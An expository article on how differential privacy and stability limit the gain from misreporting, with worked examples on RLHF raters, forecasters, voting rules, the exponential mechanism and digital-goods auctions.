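# Differential privacy and algorithmic stability as sources of approximate incentive compatibility

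## Background: raters, reports and the gain from lying

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. It comes from the study of confidential databases, but computer scientists and economists also use it in mechanism design, the theory of how to reach a decision from what people report when some of them may lie. If no single report can change a decision much, nobody can gain much by submitting a false one. A decision rule that leaves only a small gain from lying is called approximately incentive compatible. Computer scientists call an algorithm stable if its output barely changes when one of its inputs changes, and differential privacy is an exact and fairly strict form of stability.

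### A rater who exaggerates

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward function, which scores every possible answer, and then trains the model to produce answers that score well. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues point out in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that existing methods typically assume that raters are honest. But a rater who cares how the model will behave has a reason to mark answers dishonestly.

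In a small example, five raters each give a number from 0 to 10 for how cautious a model should be with medical questions, and the developer sets the model to the mean. Their true views are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, so honest reports produce 5.4. If the rater who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.0. If that rater's satisfaction is 1 when the model is set to 7 and falls by 0.1 for every point of distance, the lie raises it from 0.84 to 0.90. The rater who wants 4 can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 5.2, and the developer then learns very little from two of the five reports. In a pool of 500 raters, the same change from 7 to 10 would move the mean by 0.006 and raise the rater's satisfaction by 0.0006.

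Real preference learning is more complicated than taking a mean, and that can make the problem worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a worst case for one published method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, in which a single rater disagrees sharply with all the others and overstates a preference about a feature of the answers that no rater, including the liar, cares about. Even with plenty of data, the trained model has almost no value to the raters on average, while the best available model would have close to the maximum. The example doesn't show how often raters behave this way, but it does show that one dishonest rater among many can do serious harm.

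### Mechanisms, utility and truthfulness

Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, sets out the standard definitions. A mechanism M is a rule, possibly randomised, that turns everyone's reports into an outcome. Each participant has a utility u, a number between 0 and 1 for how much they like each outcome. Let x be a list of reports in which a given participant tells the truth, and x′ the same list with that one report replaced by something false. The mechanism is exactly truthful, or strategyproof, if

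E[u(M(x))] ≥ E[u(M(x′))]

for every participant, every false report and every set of reports by the others. E stands for the average over the mechanism's own random choices, so the definition assumes people who care about expected utility and have no particular taste for or against risk. Truth-telling is then a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report does better whatever everyone else does. That is a lot to ask of a mechanism, and it is convenient for the participants, who need not guess what the others will report.

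The approximate version subtracts a small allowance from the right-hand side. A mechanism is ε-truthful if

E[u(M(x))] ≥ E[u(M(x′))] − ε,

so that no misreport gains more than ε. Because utility runs from 0 to 1, ε is a share of the whole distance between a participant's worst and best outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same definition for RLHF, with one refinement. A lying rater in their model answers every comparison as a person with different tastes would answer it, instead of flipping individual answers afterwards. They chose this because people's answers are noisy even when honest, and a rater who cleaned up the noise after the fact would be hard to tell from one who was lying.

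Few mechanisms are exactly truthful. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a deterministic voting rule accepts every possible ranking of the options and can elect any of three or more of them, it either lets one fixed voter decide or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Many designers therefore accept a small gain from lying, preferably one that shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows.

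Ordinary preference training is close enough to voting for this to matter. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that standard RLHF in effect combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it. Suppose two voters rank four options c, b, d, a and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, c wins with 7 points to b's 6. If the third voter submits b, a, d, c instead, b wins with 7 points to c's 6, which the third voter prefers.

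Each way around the theorem has a drawback. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is exactly truthful, since a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. But this method ignores all the other ballots. Payments can make honesty worthwhile in some settings, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them often impractical for RLHF. Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, describe the set of exactly truthful mechanisms that work without money as "extremely limited". Requiring exact truthfulness can also remove most of the benefit a preference learner was meant to deliver.

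### Learning from experts, and regret

The other relevant theory is prediction with expert advice, in which a learner consults N experts over T rounds. In each round the experts report forecasts, the learner makes its own prediction (commonly by picking one expert at random, with probabilities that depend on past performance), the event happens or doesn't, and the learner and each expert incur a loss between 0 and 1. A common choice is the quadratic loss, the square of the difference between forecast and result. An expert who gave rain a 90% chance loses 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't.

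In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017), an expert first forms a private belief and then reports a forecast, which may differ from that belief.

Regret is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. The table shows three experts over three rounds and a learner who picks each expert with probability one third in each round.

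| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Expert C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Learner | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Expert A did best overall, so the learner's regret is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Regret compares the learner with the best single expert followed throughout. A learner who switched to the best expert in every round would have lost only 0.2, but no learner could guarantee that. A learner who gave A half the probability after A's good first round, and B and C a quarter each, would have lost 1.025 and cut the regret to 0.425. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) recounts that standard algorithms of this kind keep regret to the order of √(T ln N). That grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round falls towards zero over a long run, and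 such algorithms are called "no-regret".

Strategic experts make this comparison unreliable, because the table records what they reported, which may differ from what they believed. Suppose expert C's private forecasts would have lost only 0.2 in total, but C reported bolder ones. The learner's regret is still 0.5, measured against A, but its belief regret, measured against the expert whose true beliefs would have lost least, is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. The learner has missed the best available information, and its records don't show this. When every expert reports honestly, the two kinds of regret are equal.

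### Being listened to, and getting one's way

Participants in these systems can want two quite different things, and the difference affects which remedies work.

Forecasters often want to be selected. Freeman and colleagues give the example of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme that named its top 2% of forecasters "Superforecasters" and rewarded them with perks such as paid conference travel. The 2024 paper *Incentive-compatible Bandits* describes a simple version of this situation, in which a learner invites one weather forecaster from a pool each day and each forecaster wants to maximise their chance of being invited next.

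The quadratic loss is a proper loss, which means that an expert who cares only about their own expected loss does best by reporting their true belief. An expert who wants to be selected, as in a contest for the best score, can do better by misreporting. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice correctly forecasts 0.5, while Bob forecasts 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice cannot win even though she is the best forecaster. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time. The paper also reports that the winner of a 2017 forecasting competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, admitted to skewing their predictions.

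Whether experts report honestly depends on exactly what they are assumed to want. Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that an expert wants a high weight in the learner's calculation. Under that assumption, the quadratic loss keeps experts honest in the standard algorithms they study. Freeman and colleagues object that doubling every expert's weight would not change anyone's influence. In their model, an expert wants a high share of the total weight, which is the probability of being selected, and the same loss no longer guarantees honesty. This assumption is more realistic for a competition, where reputation is mostly relative.

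A rater who compares a model's answers usually wants the model to behave as the rater would like, rather than credit for good judgement. Kleine Buening and colleagues accordingly define a rater's utility as the value of the finished system by that rater's own standards. Raters' reports are also harder to check than forecasters'. A forecast can be compared with the weather that follows, but no later event can expose a rater who falsely claims to prefer the shorter answer. A mechanism can therefore score forecasters' reports against outcomes but not raters', though it can limit the influence of any one report from either group.

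Some misreporting fits neither aim. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of consumer weather forecasters, who may report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike unexpected rain. These forecasters are trying to please an audience, and a better rule for combining forecasts would not obviously stop them.

### Differential privacy

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give its original purpose as learning useful things about a population while learning nothing about any individual in it. The method is to randomise the output so that it would be nearly as likely whatever any one person had contributed. Let x and x′ be two sets of data that differ in one person's input. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

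Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

For small ε, the factor e^ε is about 1 + ε, so at ε = 0.1 one person can make an outcome at most about 10% more likely. The looser (ε, δ) version adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

Randomised response is the simplest example of differential privacy and is older than the definition. Survey researchers in the mid-twentieth century found that people gave evasive answers to embarrassing questions, and S. L. Warner proposed randomised response as a remedy. OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* recounts this history. In a version that Ligett (2016) uses for teaching in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, the respondent to a yes/no question flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is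 yes therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the corresponding ratio for "no" is also 3, so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

A "yes" now proves little about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the share p of the population that would truthfully say yes. The expected share of recorded yeses is 1/4 + p/2, so if 40% of the recorded answers are yes, the estimate of p is about 30%. The coins add noise that makes this estimate less precise, and only a larger sample can average it out.

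Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy on real data, according to NIST, the US standards agency. McSherry and Talwar connected it to lying as early as 2007, observing in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that participants with a limited effect on the outcome have a limited incentive to misreport.

Another way to compare two random outputs is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that their distributions give to the same event. In randomised response the chance of a "yes" is 0.75 for one kind of respondent and 0.25 for the other, so the distance is 0.5. Differential privacy instead limits the ratio of the two probabilities. A small ε guarantees a small total variation distance, but the converse can fail when events are rare. If a rater's report raises the chance of some unusual outcome from zero to one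 in a thousand, the distance may be only 0.001, but no finite ε bounds the ratio.

Sensitivity is the most that one participant's input can change a computed quantity. For the mean of five scores between 0 and 10 it is 2 points, and for the mean of 500 such scores it is 0.02. Low sensitivity alone does not make a mechanism differentially private. A mechanism that reports the exact mean might output 5.400 with certainty under one set of reports and 5.406 with certainty under another. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is then 1, the largest possible, even though hardly anyone would care about a difference of 0.006.

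Random noise closes that gap, and the designer needs more of it when sensitivity is higher. The Laplace mechanism, a standard tool, adds noise whose average size is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.1, that is about 0.2 points for the mean of 500 raters' scores, which a developer could probably tolerate, but about 20 points for the mean of five raters' scores, which is twice the width of the scale.

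## Why bounded influence makes lying nearly worthless

McSherry and Talwar observed in 2007 that if a mechanism is ε-differentially private and every participant's utility lies between 0 and 1, the mechanism is also ε-truthful. The proof is only a few lines long, and the designer doesn't need to know what the participants want.

### The proof

As before, x contains a participant's honest report and x′ has a lie in its place. Roth gives the proof for a mechanism with a finite set of possible outcomes o. The expected utility of telling the truth is the utility of each outcome times its probability, added up over all outcomes:

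E[u(M(x))] = Σ u(o) · Pr[M(x) = o].

The definition of differential privacy applies in both directions, because x and x′ differ in one report whichever of them comes first. Each outcome is therefore at least e^(−ε) times as likely under the truth as under the lie. No utility is negative, so putting this smaller quantity in place of each probability can only lower the sum:

E[u(M(x))] ≥ Σ u(o) · e^(−ε) · Pr[M(x′) = o] = e^(−ε) · E[u(M(x′))].

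An honest participant's expected utility is thus at least e^(−ε) times E[u(M(x′))], the expected utility from the best lie. Lying gains at most (1 − e^(−ε)) · E[u(M(x′))], which is at most ε because expected utility cannot exceed 1 and 1 − e^(−ε) never exceeds ε.

Published versions differ slightly in the constant. McSherry and Talwar give e^ε − 1, while Pai and Roth give 2ε, because they start from the same inequality in the other direction and round it differently. All are valid for ε up to 1.

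The argument holds for every set of reports by the other participants and for every utility function. Roth shows that the converse also holds. If a utility function equals 1 on some event S and 0 everywhere else, its expected value is the probability of S, so the inequality between expected utilities becomes the definition of differential privacy. A designer who wants this proportional guarantee for people whose preferences are unknown therefore needs differential privacy. But the proof does not depend on x containing the truth, so it also shows that every other report is nearly optimal, which is a separate problem.

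### A tighter bound

The gain is also at most the total variation distance between the outcomes under the truth and under the lie. To see this, write the gain as

Σ u(o) · (Pr[M(x′) = o] − Pr[M(x) = o]).

The sum is largest for a participant who has utility 1 for every outcome that the lie makes more likely and 0 for every other outcome. For that participant, the sum equals the total probability that the lie adds to the outcomes with utility 1, which is the total variation distance.

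Ding, He and Zhu (2026), in *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries*, give a short proof of how large the distance can be. Take any set S of outcomes, and let a be its probability under the lie and b its probability under the truth. Differential privacy gives a ≤ e^ε · b, so a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) · b. For the outcomes outside S it gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε · (1 − a), so a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1) · (1 − a). Adding the two inequalities and solving for a − b gives

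a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For small ε this is about ε/2, half of what the first proof allowed. No general bound can be lower, because randomised response reaches it. With ε = ln 3 the formula gives (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which is exactly the distance between the two kinds of respondent in the coin-flipping survey.

| ε | First bound on the gain, 1 − e^(−ε) | Tighter bound, tanh(ε/2) |
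|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

At ε = 3, a participant could in principle gain 90% of everything at stake by lying, so the guarantee barely limits the incentive to lie.

For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the same steps give a bound of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) has an equivalent formula, δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). When ε is small, a nonzero δ adds about δ to the possible gain, so a δ of one in a million makes no practical difference to one rater's incentives.

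Total variation distance also measures how well an outsider could detect the lie. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) describes an observer who sees only the outcome and guesses which of two inputs produced it. The observer can mistake either input for the other, and the smallest possible sum of these two error rates is 1 minus the distance. At a distance of 0.05, the sum is at least 0.95, compared with 1 for an observer who ignores the outcome. When influence is this small, the outcome reveals almost nothing about whether a particular rater lied.

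### What the proof assumes

Differential privacy limits the effect of one input, so the bound protects against a rater only if "one input" means everything that rater controls. Suppose a developer trains a model with ε = 0.1 per preference label, and a rater submits 50 labels. Pai and Roth show that changing k inputs raises the limiting factor from e^ε to e^(kε), so the rater's ε is 5 and the possible gain rises from 0.05 to 0.987. The same multiplication applies to a person with several accounts or a group of raters who coordinate.

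Utility is scaled from 0 to 1 by convention, so a small bound can still allow a large gain in money. If a participant's best and worst outcomes differ in value by B, the possible gain is B · tanh(ε/2). A company for which a decision is worth 10 million dollars could gain up to 500,000 dollars in expectation at ε = 0.1, which is a strong reason to lie. Roth also warns that the proportional version of the guarantee fails when utilities can be negative. For example, if honesty gives equal chances of +1 and −1, the average is 0. If a lie shifts the chances to 52% and 48%, the average rises to 0.04, which is not a multiple of 0. The additive bound still holds, because adding 1 to every utility doesn't change anyone's choices. The utilities then have a range of 2 and the total variation distance is 0.02, so the gain is at most 0.04.

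The bound also requires that a rater's report affect their utility only through the output. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes that differential privacy and several related kinds of stability survive post-processing, meaning any further computation on the output that doesn't reuse the original data. The bound therefore still holds if the rater cares about a product later built on the model, but it doesn't cover a reward attached to the report itself. If a platform pays raters a bonus for agreeing with the majority, a dissenting rater gains the whole bonus by lying, however much noise the developer adds in training.

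A direct effect of this kind can also favour honesty. Roth considers a participant whose final result depends on both the mechanism's output and their own report, and assumes that the truth is the best report for each fixed output. The ε bound then still holds for the combined result, and some lies leave the participant worse off.

The theorem bounds the average gain from lying, taken over the mechanism's random choices. It still holds for risk-averse participants if their utility functions already reflect that aversion. But someone who treats a one-in-a-thousand chance as if it were one in fifty may expect to gain more from a lie than the bound allows. A rater who wrongly believes that one report will be decisive may also lie, even though the theorem limits their average gain.

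Finally, the random draw must follow the stated probabilities, and participants must be unable to predict it. Suppose a computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses option A if the number is below 0.50 and option B otherwise. A rater's false report would move the boundary to 0.52. If the rater doesn't know the number, lying raises the probability of A by two percentage points. But a rater who knows the number will be 0.51 can lie and be certain of changing the outcome from B to A.

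Rerunning the mechanism also weakens the guarantee. According to Pai and Roth, anything computed from two runs at ε has a guarantee of only 2ε, and McSherry and Talwar's general rule is that the values of ε add up. If a developer trains ten models at ε = 0.1 and keeps a favourite, the total ε is 1 and the possible gain rises from 0.05 to 0.46. This assumes that the developer chooses the favourite without consulting the raters' reports again. A developer who works out the probabilities and takes the likeliest option removes the randomness and loses the whole guarantee. The loss from reruns that keep the randomness is gradual and predictable, whereas Pai and Roth point out that exactly truthful mechanisms may lose their incentive properties when combined.

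### Other kinds of stability

For a single decision, a designer only needs to limit the total variation distance, since the gain from lying is at most that distance. Differential privacy is more than is needed. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) treats such a limit as a guarantee in its own right, equivalent to (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = 0.

The random-ballot method limits each voter's influence without being ε-differentially private. With 1,000 voters, each ballot has a 0.001 probability of deciding the result. But an option's only supporter raises its chance of winning from zero to 0.001, and ε-differential privacy doesn't allow an increase from zero for any finite ε.

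The difference matters when the same people influence many decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, each with a fresh draw, the chance that a given ballot decides at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An ε-differentially private mechanism with the same distance per decision has ε = 0.002, and its total distance over 1,000 decisions is at most about 0.03. This is because the average logarithm of the probability ratio, known as the KL divergence, is at most about ε²/2 per decision, which adds up to at most about 0.002. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total distance to √(0.002/2).

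Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) found the same difference in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, which studies how far chance features of a sample can mislead an analyst who chooses questions after seeing earlier answers. When the analyst works with T separate samples, their error bound grows in proportion to T under total variation stability, but only the δ part grows with T under differential privacy.

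An older idea of stability in learning theory concerns a learner's errors. In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved that many regularised learning methods, which penalise complicated solutions, are uniformly stable: removing one of n training examples changes the loss on any new example by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Bassily and colleagues explain that the traditional notions limit changes in error, whereas differential privacy requires the probability distribution of the outputs to change little, so a differentially private algorithm has to be random.

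A deterministic learner can therefore be uniformly stable and still allow profitable lies, because a rater's utility need not resemble the learner's loss. When utility changes smoothly with the output, stability without noise is enough to keep the gain from lying small, as in the earlier pool of 500 raters, where exaggerating gained almost nothing. But suppose a hospital will use the model only if its caution setting is at least 5.4, and a rater wants only for the hospital to use it. A false report that moves the mean from 5.397 to 5.403 achieves this.

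### Large populations

Economists had their own reason to expect honesty in large groups: one person among many is rarely pivotal. Suppose 1,001 people vote between two options, and 1,000 of them vote by independent fair coin tosses. The last voter matters only if the others split 500 to 500, which happens about 2.5% of the time. If each of the others favours one option with probability 55%, the chance of a tie falls to about 0.02%. Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky showed in 2000 that this pattern is general. If everyone's behaviour is somewhat unpredictable, the number of people whose choices shift the expected outcome by more than a given amount stays below a fixed limit, however large the population.

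Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish later used a similar idea to build a test for mechanisms, which they call strategy-proofness in the large. A mechanism passes if, as the population grows, truth-telling becomes nearly optimal for a participant who expects the others' reports to be drawn independently from a distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. Auctions in which all winners pay the same price pass, but those in which each winner pays their own bid fail, because a bidder still gains by bidding below their true value even in a huge market.

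In the economists' large-population argument, uncertainty about the other participants' reports discourages lying, while differential privacy relies on the mechanism's own randomness. A voter who learns that the others have split 500 to 500 is certain to be pivotal, so the large-population argument no longer helps. A differentially private mechanism limits what a liar can gain even if the liar has read every other report, but its designer must accept a noisier decision. The economists' approach needs no added noise and suits cases where participants know little about each other.

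A large population does not by itself make lying unprofitable, as Pai and Roth show with the example of a group trip. Each person is a beach type or a mountain type, and their enjoyment depends on their type, where they go and what fraction of the others go to the beach. No other individual's choice of destination affects anyone much. If everyone goes to the beach, beach types get 10 and mountain types get 5, and the payoffs reverse if everyone goes to the mountains. An organiser follows a perverse rule that sends everyone to the destination the minority prefers. If mountain types have a majority of one, everyone goes to the beach. But if a single mountain type claims to be a beach type, mountain types become the reported minority, everyone goes to the mountains, and the liar's payoff rises from 5 to 10.

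In *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012), Kearns, Pai and colleagues combined the two traditions using joint differential privacy, a variant for mechanisms that give each participant a separate result. A navigation service, for example, takes each driver's destination and returns a route. A driver's own route must depend on that driver's destination, but the other drivers' routes, taken together, should depend on it very little. Suppose that no driver can gain more than α by ignoring the suggested route. By Pai and Roth's account, a driver who reports honestly and follows the suggested route then comes within 2ε + α of the best possible result, provided the other drivers do the same.

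### The exponential mechanism

A developer often has to choose one option from a list, and the obvious method is to add up the raters' scores and pick the option with the highest total. This is far less stable than averaging. Suppose 1,000 raters score options A and B between 0 and 1, and the honest totals are 500.2 for A and 500.0 for B. One rater truly values A at 0.3 and B at 0.9. If this rater instead reports 0 for A and 1 for B, the totals become 499.9 and 500.1. The average scores move by only 0.0003 and 0.0001, but B now wins, and the rater's utility rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

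The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in the same 2007 paper, replaces the sharp switch with a gradual one. Let q(x, r) be the score of option r given the reports x, and let Δ be the largest sensitivity of this score for any option. The mechanism chooses r with probability proportional to

exp(ε · q(x, r) / (2Δ)).

Better options are more likely to be chosen, and a larger ε strengthens this tendency. With ε = 0.1 in the example above, lying lowers the chance of A only from 50.25% to 49.75%, so the rater gains 0.003 instead of 0.6.

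Roth proves that the mechanism is ε-differentially private as follows. If one participant changes their report, no option's score moves by more than Δ, so no option's weight changes by more than a factor of e^(ε/2). To get probabilities, the mechanism divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which also changes by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). Each option's probability therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Some accounts of the mechanism leave out the 2 in the formula, which makes the guarantee 2ε for a score with sensitivity 1.

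The mechanism sometimes picks an inferior option, but rarely one that is much worse than the best. With N options, the probability that the chosen option scores at least (2Δ/ε)(ln N + t) below the best is at most e^(−t), for any t above zero. Each option that far behind has at most e^(−t)/N times the best option's weight, and there are at most N such options, so their combined weight is at most e^(−t) times the best option's weight. The bound on the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Going from 10 options to 1,000 triples ln N, from 2.3 to 6.9.

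A bound on the average shortfall follows from a lemma in the work of Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*. They take the score to be total welfare, the sum of all participants' utilities, which has a sensitivity of 1. Among all possible ways of randomising, the exponential mechanism maximises

expected welfare + (2/ε) · entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It ranges from 0, when one option is certain, to ln N, when all N options are equally likely. A rule that always picks the best option has an entropy of 0, so its combined total is the highest possible welfare. The exponential mechanism's total is at least as high, and entropy contributes at most 2 ln(N)/ε of it, so the mechanism's expected welfare is at most 2 ln(N)/ε below the highest possible.

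Huang and Kannan used the same lemma to design payments that make the mechanism exactly truthful. Each participant's utility after payment equals the combined measure minus an amount that the participant cannot affect, so reporting honestly maximises that utility. Without payments, the mechanism is only approximately truthful.

### A thousand raters and ten options

Suppose 1,000 raters each report their utilities, between 0 and 1, for 10 versions of a model. The developer picks a version with probability proportional to exp(ε × total utility / 2), with ε = 0.1. By the general bound, no rater can gain more than tanh(0.05), or about 0.05, by lying. The expected loss of total welfare is at most 2 ln(10)/0.1, or about 46, which is 0.046 per rater.

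The loss is usually smaller than this. If the best version has an average utility of 0.60 and the other nine have 0.50, the best one gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of each of the others. The developer picks it 94% of the time, and the average loss is 0.006. If the others are at 0.55, the developer picks the best only 57% of the time, but a mistake loses only 0.05, so the average loss is 0.021. This is close to the largest average loss that any arrangement of scores can produce, about 0.022.

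The gain from lying is also smaller than the general bound, because an honest report already pushes the outcome towards what the rater wants, and a lie can add only the influence that the honest report leaves unused. A rater with utility 1 for one version and 0 for the rest gains nothing by exaggerating. Under this mechanism, no lie can gain more than ε/32, or about 0.003. This limit follows because, as the report moves gradually from the true utilities u to false ones b, expected utility changes at a rate of ε/2 times the covariance between u and b − u, which cannot exceed 1/16 when both u and b lie between 0 and 1. This sharper figure applies only if raters can state their whole utility for each option and the developer simply adds up their reports. The figure of 0.05 holds for any mechanism with the same ε.

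Lowering ε reduces the gain from lying but increases the welfare loss. Reducing both requires more raters. With 100,000 raters and ε = 0.01, the general bound on the gain is 0.005 and the bound on the average loss is 0.0046. With 20 raters and ε = 0.1, the choice is close to random. An option that every rater scores at 1, against nine that they all score at 0, wins only 23% of the time.

### Pricing a digital good

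McSherry and Talwar's main application was an auction for something that costs nothing to copy, such as software. Each of n bidders has a private value between 0 and 1 for one copy, and the seller wants the single price that brings in the most revenue.

The obvious way to set a price is to collect bids and charge the price that maximizes revenue. That price always equals some bidder's own bid, which gives that bidder a strong reason to bid lower. Suppose three bidders have values of 1, 0.4 and 0.3. If they bid truthfully, a price of 1 sells one copy for a revenue of 1, compared with 0.8 at a price of 0.4 and 0.9 at a price of 0.3. The top bidder buys at 1 and gets no surplus. If that bidder bids 0.4 instead, the best price falls to 0.3 and their surplus rises to 0.7.

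Adding noise to the best price would work badly, because revenue can fall sharply at a slightly higher price. If 100 bidders all have a value of 0.50, a price of 0.50 earns 50 and a price of 0.51 earns nothing. The exponential mechanism avoids this by scoring each price on a grid of candidates by the revenue it would bring. One bidder can change the revenue at any given price by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The seller draws a price from the grid and sells to everyone who bid at least that much. For any fixed price an honest bid is best, and a bidder who overbids may have to buy at a price above their true value. Roth's result for outcomes that depend directly on a participant's report therefore applies, and the auction is ε-truthful.

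With high probability, the auction's revenue falls short of what the best fixed price would earn by at most an amount on the order of ln(n)/ε. The best exactly truthful auction that Roth compares it with falls short by an amount on the order of √n. When n grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, √n grows tenfold, while ln n grows only from 9.2 to 13.8. In a large market, a seller who lets bidders gain slightly from lying therefore loses much less revenue.

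Reusche and Della Penna (2021), in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, tried a similar trade in auctions designed by a neural network. They trained the network on a single set of bids from five bidders for three items, and added noise to part of the training. Without the noise, the largest gain they found for one lying bidder was 0.337. A moderate amount of noise cut that gain to 0.151 and lowered the minimum revenue from 1.99 to 1.71. Adding still more noise raised the gain to 0.198 and lowered the minimum revenue to 1.19. They tested only a sample of cases and proved no bound for the trained auctions, so these figures are weaker evidence than a theorem about the exponential mechanism.

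## Why a small gain from lying is not yet a reason to be truthful

McSherry and Talwar's bound applies equally to all reports, so it limits the gain from telling the truth as tightly as the gain from lying. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) concluded in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that every report, honest or not, is approximately dominant in a differentially private mechanism.

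In the extreme case, a developer releases the same model whatever the raters report. This mechanism has ε = 0 and no rater can gain by lying, so it meets the definition of exact truthfulness. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about any constant rule. But raters also gain nothing by answering truthfully, so they have no reason to read the questions.

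A mechanism with a small positive ε uses the reports, but each rater's incentives are almost the same as under the constant rule. Suppose honest labelling takes an hour of careful reading and random clicking takes a minute. If a rater would pay 100 dollars to get their favourite version of the model instead of their least favourite, then at ε = 0.1 careful labels are worth at most 5 dollars more to them than random ones. A rater who values an hour at 20 dollars is better off clicking at random. They would have to value the difference between the two versions at about 400 dollars before honest labelling could be worth the time.

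Careless raters can make the developer less likely to pick the best version. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters and ten versions of a model, the developer picked the best version 94% of the time. If half of the raters click at random, the best version's lead shrinks by about half and the developer picks it only about 57% of the time. The theorems about the exponential mechanism's accuracy don't rule this out, because they compare the chosen option with the one that looks best in the reports. Nissim and colleagues note that economists have used the same lack of influence to explain free-riding, in which people leave others to pay for a public good.

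### A lie that always pays a little

Lying can even be a dominant strategy when the gain from it is small, as in a pricing example from Nissim and colleagues. A seller of a digital good must charge everyone either 0.5 or 1, and each buyer's value is slightly above one of these two prices. The seller asks for the buyers' values, draws a price with the exponential mechanism and lets anyone buy at that price, regardless of the value they reported. A buyer with the high value does best to report the low one, whatever the others do, because this makes the low price more likely.

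Suppose there are 100 buyers, each with a value of 1.2, and ε = 0.1. If they report honestly, the seller charges 1 about 92% of the time and earns about 96 on average. A single buyer who instead reports 0.7 gains 0.0018. If all of them do this, the seller charges the low price 92% of the time and average revenue falls to about 54, although the mechanism satisfies its ε bound in both cases.

The seller could hold buyers to their reports, as in the earlier auction. The lone liar then could not buy at a price of 1, and would lose about 0.18 instead of gaining 0.0018. Nissim and colleagues generalized this fix.

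### Making lies costly some of the time

Their model adds a stage after the decision, in which each participant reacts to it. A buyer buys or declines, and a family picks one of the new schools. The designer may restrict these reactions. The repaired mechanism is a lottery:

1. With probability 1 − λ, the designer runs the exponential mechanism and leaves everyone free to react as they like.
2. With probability λ, the designer draws an outcome at random without looking at the reports, and assigns each participant the reaction that would suit them best if their report were true.

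Nissim and colleagues call the rule in step 2 the commitment mechanism. Under this rule, a participant's report affects only their own reaction, not the outcome, so a lie never helps and sometimes hurts. Suppose a town builds libraries at 0.4 and 0.5 along a road that runs from 0 to 1. A resident who lives at 0.3 but claimed to live at 0.6 must use the library at 0.5, and travels 0.2 instead of 0.1.

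The designer needs this penalty to outweigh anything the lie could gain in step 1. For every true report and every false one, there must be some outcome under which the false report leads to a worse reaction. Let g be the least that such a reaction costs, and let p be the lowest probability with which the commitment mechanism draws any of the outcomes needed. A lie then loses at least λ · p · g on average in step 2. By Nissim and colleagues' count it gains less than 2ε in step 1, so honesty is strictly best whenever

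λ · p · g ≥ 2ε.

The tighter bound on the gain, tanh(ε/2), lowers the requirement to λ · p · g ≥ ε/2.

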